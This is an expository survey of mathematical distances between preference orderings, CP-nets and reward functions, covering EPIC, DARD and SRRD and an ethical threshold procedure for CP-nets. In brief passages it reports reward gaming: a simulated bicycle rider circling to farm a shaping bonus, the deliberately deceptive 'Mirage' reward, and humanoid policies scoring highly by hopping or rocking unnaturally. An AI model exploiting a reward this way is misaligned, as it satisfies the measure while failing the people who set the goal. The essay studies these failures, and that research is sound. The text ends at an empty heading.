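*Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2024) uses D to find the complete preference closest to an incomplete one. If a person ranks A, B and C in that order but can't compare a fourth option X with any of them, the closest complete preference ties X with A at the top, at a distance of 3, compared with 7 for putting X last. This is a reasonable prediction, because someone who can't compare X with anything might choose it from any menu. But if X is unranked only because nobody has collected the data, the method ties an untested option with the best one.

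### What the axioms assume

Nishimura and Ok prove that D is the only semimetric that meets four conditions:

- Distances add up along a route that adds or removes one strict comparison at a time. A removal may make an option newly best on a menu only if it is also best there under the preference at the end of the route.
- Suppose two options are unranked against each other and everything else ranks above both. Ranking one of them above the other then adds a distance of 1.
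- More generally, newly ranking a above b adds 2^(N − 1) times that distance, where N is the number of other options that did not already rank strictly above b.
- Two preferences with the same strict comparisons are at distance zero.

The third condition already assumes that every menu counts once, because 2^(N − 1) is exactly the number of menus in which b stops being a best option when a is placed above it. The axioms state clearly what D measures, but they don't give an independent reason for weighting menus equally.

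Without the second condition, each option can have its own weight, and each menu adds to the distance the total weight of the options that are best in that menu under only one of the two preferences. Nishimura and Ok suggest that an election analyst might give the two main tickets more weight than the others.

### Counting the cost of each disagreement

Choice-based distances put Ordering 1 further from the truth because they give a menu with 1 unit at stake the same weight as a menu with 9.

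In Baldiga and Green's example of choosing a capital for Tennessee, Memphis is the first choice of 42% of voters and the last choice of the other 58%, who split their first choices among Nashville, Chattanooga and Knoxville. Minimising Kendall's distance to the voters' rankings puts Nashville first and Memphis last. But if all menus are equally likely, the ranking whose choices match voters' choices most often puts Memphis first. A random voter then gets her favourite available city 52.8% of the time, slightly more often than with Nashville first. Counting how often choices disagree doesn't capture the fact that most voters would get their least favourite city whenever Memphis is available.

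Lu and Boutilier (2010), in *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, arrived at the same kind of measure from computer science, and they acknowledge that it ignores strength of preference. They mention the Borda count as one alternative, which scores an option by how many others it beats. We could then count how many available options are better than the one chosen, which requires only rankings. The averages here would still be 0.5 and 0.25, because in every disagreement exactly one available option is better than the one the agent takes.

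To get the order right, we have to weight each disagreement by the utility lost. If u is the true utility function, the result is expected regret:

Σ ν(S) × [u(best option on S) − u(option chosen from S)]

| How menus arise | Disagreement, Ordering 1 | Disagreement, Ordering 2 | Expected regret, Ordering 1 | Expected regret, Ordering 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a pair, all equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 |
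| All four menus equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Always A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C 60% of the time, otherwise all three | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

One drawback of this repair is that it requires more than a ranking. We need to know that B is worth 9 rather than 1, and the first section showed that this difference alone can reverse which ordering does more harm.

Regret is also asymmetric, because it depends on whose utilities count as the true ones. If the agent with Ordering 2 has utilities of 10, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, the average regret over the four menus is 2.25 in one direction and 0.25 in the other. Taking the mean of the two would restore symmetry, but one of them measures loss by the utilities of the wrong preferences, which is irrelevant to the harm those preferences cause.

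Nishimura and Ok's option weights come close to avoiding the second drawback. With weights of 1 for A, 0 for B and 9 for C, each disagreement counts for exactly the utility lost, because the weights add up to 1 for A and B, 9 for B and C, and 10 for A and C. This works only because there are three options. With four options at evenly spaced utilities, no set of weights matches the utility gap for all six pairs. The weights also have to come from the true utilities, so the first drawback remains.

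### Justifying a distribution over menus

Both disagreement and expected regret require a distribution over menus. Weighting all menus equally makes the order of the top options matter most, because it is almost the same as assuming that each option is available half the time, independently of the others. With twenty options, the chance that none of the ten best is available is then less than one in a thousand, so the order of the bottom ten hardly matters.

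It is better to start from why options go missing. Lu and Boutilier's example is a hiring committee that ranks candidates before knowing who will accept an offer. Each candidate is independently unavailable with probability p, as in the earlier argument for giving the top of a list extra weight. If p is 0, only the top candidate matters. As p approaches 1, the two orderings become equally bad, as they are under Kendall's distance, because in the rare cases where more than one candidate is available, there are nearly always exactly two.

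This reduces the distribution to a single number, which the committee could estimate from how often past candidates turned it down. Lu and Boutilier also suggest asking the voters, though they note that this raises questions about incentives. Independence is harder to defend. The best candidates probably have the most other offers, which would make mistakes lower on the list matter more than the model implies.

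Baldiga and Green would rather observe the distribution, and they propose recording how often each choice problem arises and what people choose. The published version of their paper, *Assent-maximizing social choice* (2013), describes the method as using such data. They also consider it realistic for some menus of a given size to be more common than others. Options may come in groups that are available only when a particular issue is under discussion, and disagreement about an option everyone knows is infeasible shouldn't affect the distance.

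Past menu frequencies are a good guide only if the agent will face the same menus as the people who generated the data. Herrmann and colleagues pointed out that a more capable agent has options that a person lacks, so a record of the person's decisions may leave out the menus where the agent's mistakes would do the most harm. Distances between reward functions have a similar problem, because someone has to choose the situations on which to compare the functions (the coverage distribution).

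Simulations by Lu and Boutilier suggest that using the wrong distribution sometimes does little harm. They generated rankings of 8 candidates by 40 voters, and compared the consensus that minimises Kendall's distance with the best consensus for each value of p. For values of p from 0.01 to 0.95, the Kendall consensus caused between 0.03% and 4.8% more disagreements on average than the best consensus. In specially constructed cases with small p, it can cause almost twice as many. These figures count disagreements and don't measure how much the voters lose.

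Knowing the whole distribution isn't always necessary. Someone choosing between Ordering 1 and Ordering 2 only has to judge whether A is missing often enough for the menu of B and C to pass the one-ninth threshold from the first section.

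## Distances between CP-nets and the test of ethical priorities

The distances so far compare rankings of options. But many real options are combinations of features, and there are too many combinations to rank one by one. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, describes preferences over all the combinations with a set of short tables. In 2018 a group of researchers proposed using the distance between two CP-nets to decide whether an AI system may act on someone's preferences or must give way to ethical priorities.

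### From tables to a partial order

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, introduce the idea with the example of a dinner. A diner chooses two features of her meal, the soup (fish or vegetable) and the wine (red or white). She prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine, but her preferred wine depends on the soup, white with fish and red with vegetable.

Each feature has a conditional preference table, with one row for every combination of values of its parents, the features it depends on. The table for soup has one row because soup has no parents. The table for wine has two rows, one for each soup. Each row holds with all else equal, so it compares meals that differ only in that feature.

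Rows can be chained to make longer comparisons. A worsening flip changes one feature to a value that its table ranks lower, and one outcome is better than another if a series of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. Starting from fish soup with white wine, the diner can flip the wine to red, then the soup to vegetable, then the wine back to white. Each step makes the meal worse, so the two tables rank all four meals.

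Most nets leave some pairs of outcomes unordered. If the diner wanted white wine with any soup, we couldn't tell from her tables whether she would rather have fish soup with red wine or vegetable soup with white, since each meal is better in one respect. Boutilier and colleagues point out that such statements imply no stance on trade-offs between features. As long as the dependencies don't form a cycle, the result is a partial order, which is transitive but may be incomplete. Three independent yes-or-no features give 8 outcomes and 28 pairs, and the net leaves 9 of those pairs unordered. With ten such features, it leaves 89% unordered.

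### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) extends Kendall tau, the count of reversed pairs, to these partial orders. A pair of outcomes adds 1 to the distance if the two nets put it in opposite order, a penalty p if only one net orders it, and nothing if the nets agree or both leave it unordered. Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one net orders gives a distance between 0 and 1.

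The penalty p must be at least 0.5. Suppose one net ranks X above Y, another ranks Y above X, and a third leaves them unordered. The first two are 1 apart on this pair, and each is p from the third, so a penalty below 0.5 would break the triangle inequality. With p = 0.5, the count before division is half the Kemeny distance, if we treat unordered pairs as ties.

A net with a single feature whose values are A, B and C is just a ranking, so this distance distinguishes Ordering 1 from Ordering 2 no better than Kendall's original count does.

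Computing the exact distance takes a lot of computation because each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of outcomes. Twenty features give over a million outcomes and about 550 billion pairs, even though the tables need at most 80 rows in total if no feature has more than two parents.

Ali, Yang and Zilles (2024) report in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* that, even for a single pair of outcomes, deciding whether a net ranks one above the other is NP-hard in general. The exception is a swap, a pair of outcomes that differ in only one feature, because we can read its order directly from a table. Loreggia and colleagues conjecture that no fast method exists for computing the exact distance.

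They also state that it is hard to decide whether two nets are at distance zero, citing an earlier result on whether two CP-nets express the same preferences. This can be hard if the dependencies form a cycle, because a long chain of flips may then contradict a preference given directly in a table. But the result doesn't seem to apply to the nets in their own paper, which have no cycles and no redundant dependencies. The paper notes that two such nets induce the same order only if they have the same dependencies and the same tables. Comparing tables is quick, so the difficulty is in measuring how far apart two different nets are.

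### Two approximations

Loreggia and colleagues propose two distances that are computed directly from the tables. Computing either one starts by copying rows where necessary, so that each feature has the same parents in both nets.

O-CPD (O-legal CP-net distance) needs an order of the features in which no feature comes before its parents in either net. It uses this order to turn each net into a complete ranking of outcomes, as a dictionary orders words. Outcomes with the better value of the first feature rank higher, the second feature breaks ties, and so on. O-CPD is the share of pairs of outcomes that the two rankings put in opposite order.

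Nobody has to write out the rankings. With m yes-or-no features, each table row on which the nets differ reverses

2^(f + m − 1 − k)

pairs, where f is the number of features that come later in the order and k is the number of parents. Suppose there are three independent features and the nets disagree only about the first. Then f is 2 and k is 0, so the disagreement reverses 2⁴ = 16 of the 28 pairs. We can check this on the ranking itself, where the four outcomes in the top half change places with the four in the bottom half, which reverses 4 × 4 pairs. Reversing the second feature's table reverses 8 pairs, and reversing the third reverses 4. The distances are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

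I-CPD (induced CP-net distance) doesn't need a shared order. Each row on which the nets differ adds 2^(m − 1 − k + s) to the total, where s is the number of features that depend directly on the row's feature. We then divide the total by its largest possible value. With three independent features, reversing any one feature's table adds 4 out of a possible 12, so the distance is 0.33.

The exact distance doesn't depend on the feature's place either. Reversing any one of the three tables reverses 4 pairs and leaves another 10 ordered in only one of the nets. With p = 0.5, the total is 4 + 10p = 9. Dividing by the 24 pairs that at least one net orders gives a distance of 0.375. O-CPD is therefore too high for the first feature and too low for the other two.

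These errors come from pairs that at least one net leaves unordered, because the dictionary method has to put them in some order. The dinner example has no such pairs, so O-CPD is exact there. Reversing the preference for soup reverses 4 of the 6 pairs of meals, and reversing both rows of the wine table reverses 2. Soup counts for more because the wine preference depends on it. Loreggia and colleagues argue that independent features leave the largest number of pairs unordered, so the three-feature example is unfavourable to O-CPD.

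A fixed order of features makes more sense when a group votes on one feature after another. Loreggia and colleagues prove that deciding each feature in turn by plurality gives the same winner as finding the nearest set of nets, measured by O-CPD, in which all the voters agree.

### How good the approximations are

The researchers had no suitable real data, so they generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each size from two to nine features. Computing the exact distance between two nine-feature nets took about 33 seconds, while each approximation took about 27 milliseconds.

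They then took three nets at a time and asked which of the first two was closer to the third. On nets that shared an order of features, O-CPD disagreed with the exact distance in about 9% of cases and I-CPD in about 13%. Both did better than simple measures based on how many table rows differ. On nets without a shared order, where O-CPD can't be used, I-CPD's values differed from the exact distance by about 7% on average. But the paper's formula for this average lets overestimates cancel underestimates, so the typical error is probably larger.

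A neural network can estimate the distance faster still. In *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) trained one with two encoders. Each encoder takes one CP-net's dependencies and tables as input, and further layers combine the two outputs into a predicted distance. For each size from three to seven features, they generated up to 1,000 nets and trained on pairs drawn from 90% of them, with the exact distance as the target. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible nets with seven features, so the network had to generalise from a tiny sample.

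It did this fairly well. With seven features, its predictions were off by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.037 for I-CPD. It was also much faster, taking 0.14 milliseconds per comparison to I-CPD's 4.65.

Yet CPMetric was worse than I-CPD at judging which of two nets is closer to a third. In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues found that CPMetric was right in 85% to 92% of cases, depending on the number of features and the version of the network, while I-CPD was right in 90% to 93%. They suspect that this is due to the direction of the errors. A method that overestimates both distances can still get the comparison right, but random errors in opposite directions can reverse it, so a method with a lower average error can still make worse comparisons.

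CPMetric also needs exact distances to learn from, and these require too much computation as CP-nets grow. The researchers hoped that a network trained on small CP-nets could help with larger ones, but left that for future work.

Ali and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only the swaps that two nets order differently. This count, which they call the swap disagreement, is quick to compute because every swap can be looked up in a table. With three independent features, reversing one table changes 4 of the 12 swaps, the same share as under I-CPD. In the dinner example, however, reversing the soup table and reversing the wine table each change 2 of the 4 swaps, so the measure does not reflect soup's larger effect on the full ranking.

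All these experiments use the exact distance as the correct answer. They show how well a fast method reproduces a count of pairs, but not whether the count corresponds to harm.

### The threshold procedure

The group wanted a distance partly to check preferences against ethics. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a procedure with two CP-nets, one for the preferences of a person or agent and one for ethical priorities. If the distance between the nets is below a threshold, the agent decides by its preferences alone. Otherwise, the procedure searches the agent's preference ordering for an acceptable compromise. A second threshold, on the distance between the decisions the two nets lead to, determines which compromises are acceptable.

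Loreggia and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and is willing to run over certain small animals. If her CP-net is too far from the ethical one, the car searches for a decision that satisfies the ethical priorities without being too much worse by her own preferences.

Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, note that keeping the two nets separate lets different parties supply them and lets designers decide later how to combine them. The tables are also easy to inspect, unlike the weights of a neural network.

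Rossi and Mattei leave open who should write the ethical net and whether CP-nets are expressive enough for it. One way to build such a model is to study what people find acceptable. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) built a preference-based graphical model of when people think it is all right to cut in line, and it predicted their judgments better than standard machine learning methods.

The group also tested the threshold procedure. According to *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, measured by the person's own preferences. This is evidence that users give up little under the procedure, but it doesn't measure how often the procedure lets a harmful preference through.

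### How a serious disagreement can pass

Loreggia and colleagues state that O-CPD gives more weight to features early in the order, and that a different order can change the result. They don't discuss what this means for an ethical threshold, but we can work it out with an example.

Suppose the ethical net for a car contains three independent preferences: quiet music over loud, keeping to the speed limit over exceeding it, and braking for pedestrians over driving on. The better choice is worth 1 unit of utility for music, 10 for speed and 100 for braking. Three drivers each disagree with the ethical net about one feature, and O-CPD takes the features in the order music, speed, braking.

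| Driver's disagreement | O-CPD | I-CPD | Exact distance | Loss if the driver decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers loud music | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Prefers to speed | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.375 | 10 |
| Prefers not to brake | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.375 | 100 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the procedure overrules the driver who likes loud music and lets the one who won't brake follow her own preferences. The second threshold doesn't help, because the procedure applies it only to drivers who exceed the first.

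Switching to I-CPD or the exact distance removes the effect of the order, but then all three drivers get the same score and no threshold can stop only the dangerous one. This happens because a CP-net doesn't record how much each feature matters. It can express that braking is better than not braking and that quiet music is better than loud, but not that the first preference is more important.

Adding features makes a single disagreement look smaller. If the ethical net has ten independent features, reversing the preference over one of them gives an I-CPD of 0.1 and an exact distance of about 0.25. O-CPD is about 0.001 if that feature comes last.

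A defender of O-CPD can reply that the designer should put braking first. When the features are independent, any order is allowed, and putting braking first raises the dangerous driver's distance to 0.57. This works less well if several features are equally serious, because each feature counts half as much as the one before it. Dependencies also limit the choice of order. If the right way to brake depends on the speed and the road surface, both have to come before braking.

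Lowering the threshold would stop the dangerous driver too. But with three independent features, 0.14 is the smallest distance between any two different nets, so a threshold below that would permit no disagreement, even about music.

The ethical test would be better without music. The distances require both nets to have the same features, and Loreggia and colleagues list comparing nets with different features as future work. However, if none of the other preferences depends on music, the designer can delete it from the driver's net before comparing the two. A single threshold then makes sense as long as the remaining features are about equally serious.

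Another option is to use a formalism that does record priorities. Lexicographic preference trees rank features by importance, and Minyi Li and Borhan Kazimipour published a distance for them in 2018. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, by Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, considers fuzzy constraints for safety-critical cases. Under these constraints, an option's overall score is its worst individual score, so good scores on music and speed can't make up for a failure to brake.

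The designer could also keep CP-nets and check every decision against the second threshold, even when the two nets are close. This would catch the driver who won't brake if the distance between decisions gives braking enough weight. Someone would still have to supply that weight, since it isn't in either net.

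## EPIC: comparing reward functions without training a policy

A reward function scores every step with a number, so unlike a CP-net, it can express that braking matters more than music. But two reward functions can differ at every step and still lead to the same behaviour, so subtracting one from the other may show a large difference where there is no disagreement. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It removes the differences that don't affect the best policies, then correlates what is left.

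### Changes that leave the best policies alone

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step for some potential Φ. Designers use shaping to speed up learning. For example, if an agent earns a reward only when it reaches a distant goal, a potential that rises as the agent gets closer gives it feedback along the way.

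Other bonuses can teach the wrong behaviour. In his slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle whose rider learned to go round in circles. The rider earned a bonus for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so every lap earned more. The slides present a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which traces some well-known failures like this to bonuses that don't come from a potential. With a potential, and ignoring discounting, the rider would lose exactly as much on each lap by moving away from the goal as it gained by moving towards it.

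*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, unless we know something about the environment, any change other than rescaling and shaping may make the resulting policy worse. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if rescaling and shaping can turn one into the other. Adding a constant to every reward also gives an equivalent reward function, because in an endless discounted task it has the same effect as shaping with a constant potential.

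### The canonical form

EPIC starts by converting each reward function into a canonical form, which is the same for all its shaped versions. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, it is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over an action A and two independent states, S and S′, all picked at random. The formula takes the reward for the step, adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts both the average reward for leaving s and γ times the overall average reward.

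To see why shaping cancels, suppose we raise the potential of s by 1. The reward for the step falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the total stays the same. If we raise the potential of s′ by 1, the reward for the step rises by γ. The average reward for leaving s′ falls by 1, and the formula adds γ times that average, so the total again stays the same. The remaining terms contain only the average potentials of S and S′, which cancel because both states come from the same distribution.

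For example, suppose a robot moves between two rooms and earns 1 for every step that ends in the right room. Let γ be 0.5, and let the potential be 0 in the left room and 4 in the right.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Left to right | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Right to left | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Right to right | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

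Under the shaped reward, the average reward is 1.5 for transitions that start in the left room, −2.5 for those that start in the right room, and −0.5 overall. The canonical value of moving from left to right is therefore 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The shaped reward seems to penalize staying in the right room, but going there and staying is still the best policy. The correlation between the two columns of rewards is only 0.6, but their canonical forms are identical.

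### The Pearson distance

The second step is to compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions, and to convert it into the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exactly opposite ones and 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Without the square root, it would violate the triangle inequality. Suppose two rewards are uncorrelated with each other but each has a correlation of 0.71 with a third. If the distance were 1 − ρ, the first two would be 1 apart, but their distances to the third would add up to only 0.59.

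The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to query. Researchers can query it enough to build a stand-in within ε of it, then compare every candidate with the stand-in. A candidate's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in.

The running example has only one situation, so the canonical form just subtracts each agent's average score from its scores. With equal weight on the three options, the EPIC distance from the true utilities is 0.09 for Ordering 1 and 0.82 for Ordering 2. Ordering 1 also has the lower average loss over the four menus, but when A is always available, its loss is 1 and Ordering 2's is 0.

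Gleave and colleagues would defend the larger distance. They discuss almost the same case, in which a user ranks three states A, B, C and an agent learns A, C, B. The usual way to evaluate a learned reward, the rollout method, is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. In this case the test would reveal no problem, because the agent goes to A. But if A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user ranks last. The rollout method can also make a good reward function look bad if the training fails.

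But the EPIC distance depends on the coverage distribution. If we leave C out of the comparison, Ordering 1 gets the largest possible distance, 1, and Ordering 2 gets 0. If we leave out B, both get 0.

### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret from using the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. If R is the true reward and D is its distance from the wrong one,

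regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K depends on how well that distribution covers the behaviour of two policies, one optimal for the true reward and one optimal for the wrong reward. For every transition and time step, K times the transition's coverage probability must be at least each policy's probability of making that transition at that step. If either policy can make a transition that has zero coverage probability, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

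The bound is very loose. In the running example, K is 3 because each agent always picks its favourite and the coverage distribution gives each option a weight of one third. ‖R‖₂ is 7.8, and we can set γ to 0. The bound then limits regret to 34 for Ordering 1 and 305 for Ordering 2, although no choice among these options can lose more than 10. An intermediate step of the proof gives tighter limits of 4.9 and 44, but only the limit for Ordering 1 is informative. K can be far larger in larger problems, reaching the number of actions times the square of the number of states under uniform coverage.

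The theorem establishes that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, as long as the coverage is adequate. Gleave and colleagues extend this to continuous states and actions for rewards that change smoothly. Skalse and colleagues later proved that EPIC doesn't bound worst-case regret as a share of the true reward's range, a stricter guarantee that their own STARC distances provide.

A large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee any regret. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* argues that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. If the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever action it takes, all policies earn the same on average, so the regret is zero however much the rewards differ. A lower bound is possible only for a distance that takes the environment into account.

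### Evidence from grids and mazes

The researchers first compared reward functions whose relationships they already knew. On a 3 × 3 grid, two reward functions called Path and Cliff have the same best policy if the agent always moves where it intends to. If the agent might slip, the best policy for Cliff switches from the middle row to the top one, because taking a penalty of 1 is better than risking a fall off the cliff, which carries a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27. The rollout method would show no difference unless the test used a slippery grid.

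Correlating the total returns of whole episodes is simpler, but it fails when episodes start in different states, because shaping changes each return by an amount that depends on the starting state. In a task where an agent moves along a line, return correlation gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. Return correlation did better in one respect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where it gave a smaller distance between a running reward and a backflip reward if both favoured the same direction. EPIC gave about 0.71 for every such pair, regardless of direction.

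EPIC is also fast. A rough version took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons in the line task, while training policies on the rewards would have taken over four hours.

The main test used PointMaze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned four reward functions from data generated with the true reward. One came from regression on reward labels, one from preferences between trajectories, and two from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true one using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. Then they trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. In the table, returns closer to zero are better.

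| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
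| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, small distances went with good policies and large distances with bad ones. This held in the changed maze too, even though the researchers had measured the distances only in the original. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Someone who judged the AIRL rewards by those policies would have missed the problem.

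The comparison covers only four rewards, two good and two bad, and the distances are less useful for telling the good ones apart. In the changed maze, the preference-based reward trained better policies than both the regression reward, which was closer to the true reward, and the true reward itself. Some rewards are probably easier to learn from than others, and EPIC does not measure that.

### Mirage

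The last row of the table is a reward function that Gleave and colleagues designed to defeat distances like theirs. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot, and an expert has no reason to go there. With expert coverage, the distance between Mirage and the true reward is therefore only 0.00005, smaller than for any of the learned rewards. Yet a policy trained on Mirage performs about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward.

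The regret bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful. The optimal policy for Mirage goes to a place that the coverage distribution almost never includes, so K would have to be huge.

The mixture exposes the flaw in Mirage, raising the distance to 0.397, because it gets round the wall like the expert and then wanders at random. But the researchers knew where the flaw was. The mixture would also have missed a flaw in a place neither policy visits, while a policy trained to collect as much reward as possible might well find it.

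Poor coverage can also make good rewards look bad. When the researchers confined the random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the distance for the regression reward rose from 0.036 to 0.705, while the distance for Mirage fell to 0.00003. They recommend covering a wide range of plausible transitions and excluding impossible ones. They add that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including rollouts, is informative only about the transitions it visits.

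### DARD: using the environment's dynamics

EPIC doesn't fully follow that recommendation, because its canonical form averages over random pairs of states, including some with no possible step between them. This is harmless if the reward function is a formula that makes sense for every pair. But a learned reward model gives unreliable scores to inputs unlike its training data, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, an example from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022).

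Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the Pearson distance but uses a model of the environment to choose the states in the averages:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ one that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term can still include impossible steps, because S″ may not be reachable from S′, but both states are close to the step being compared.

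The researchers tested DARD in a navigation task where the agent must avoid bouncing balls. A reward model fitted to a shaped version of the true reward produced policies as good as those trained on the shaped reward itself. But EPIC put this model 0.69 away from the true reward, about as far as an unrelated reward, while DARD put it 0.03 away. When the researchers trained another model on the random pairings that EPIC uses, its EPIC distance was only 0.01, which confirms that impossible transitions had caused the first model's large EPIC distance.

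In Reacher, a robot-arm task, policies trained on a regression model scored 82, and policies trained on a preference model scored 33. With random coverage, EPIC incorrectly placed the preference model slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the regression model. DARD correctly placed the regression model closer, but its distances of 0.050 for the regression model and 0.064 for the preference model barely reflect how much worse the preference model was.

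DARD needs a good model of the environment and assumes the environment will stay the same. EPIC doesn't assume this, so it can apply to a maze whose wall has moved. DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, because comparing them leaves mostly noise. In PointMaze, with random coverage, DARD's distance between a reward learned by regression and the true reward was 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. Making each time step five times longer reduced DARD's distance to 0.016. The researchers had already lengthened the time steps in Reacher for the same reason.

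### SRRD: working with sparse samples

EPIC and DARD are also less reliable when the data contain only a small fraction of the possible transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid. It has at least 10,000 possible transitions between squares, but an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares makes fewer than 400 of them. Missing transitions distort the averages in the canonical form, so some of the shaping remains. In a simulation with eight states and complete data, EPIC gave the same canonical value however the reward was shaped, as it should. The standard deviation of that value rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

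Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) bases its averages on the states that follow one another in the sample. This change alone would leave some shaping behind, so SRRD adds four more averages to cancel it:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ is the set of states that follow s′, and S₂ is the set that follow s. S₃ is the set of all starting states in the sample, and S₄ is the set of states that follow them. S₅ is the set of states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ is the set that follow those in S₂. The sample may lack some of the transitions in the last two terms, but it usually contains at least some of them, because S₄ includes the states in S₁ and S₃ includes those in S₂.

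Nyanhongo and colleagues derive limits on the shaping that remains, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. The limit is M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. The proof assumes that both samples contain the same transitions, and that hardly any are missing except those that go against the environment's normal order. The comparison favours SRRD somewhat, because the largest possible canonical reward increases with the number of terms, and SRRD has eight while the others have four.

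The experiments offer more direct support. They used sampled transitions to compare a reward function with a shaped version of itself, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with less data than EPIC or DARD did. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did little better than a plain correlation that ignored shaping.

A second test used each distance to identify which agent a reward function came from, by finding the most similar reward functions whose agents were known. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of 28 combinations of task and reward type. In one combat simulation it was right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for DARD and 64% for EPIC, though most of the gains were only a few percentage points. The test shows that SRRD is better at recognising rewards from the same source, but it doesn't measure how well SRRD predicts regret. SRRD takes longer to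 compute than EPIC. Doubling the samples used for the averages quadruples the computation, as it does for DARD.

### When the reference reward is wrong

All three distances compare a candidate reward function with a reference. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for evaluating reward functions without training a policy when a dataset already contains true rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to compare models that compute rewards from images and text with the true reward. Fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance in every environment tested, and policies trained on the fine-tuned models also learned faster.

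*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains policies on it and revises it based on the results. Additional rounds brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. They cite an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence.

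The reference reward may be a poor guide to what people want. In the same study, two raters watched policies for simulated humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that earned about as much by making the robot hop backwards or rock in place. A candidate at an EPIC distance of zero from that reference would reward these behaviors just as highly.

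## STARC: distances that rise and fall with worst-case regret

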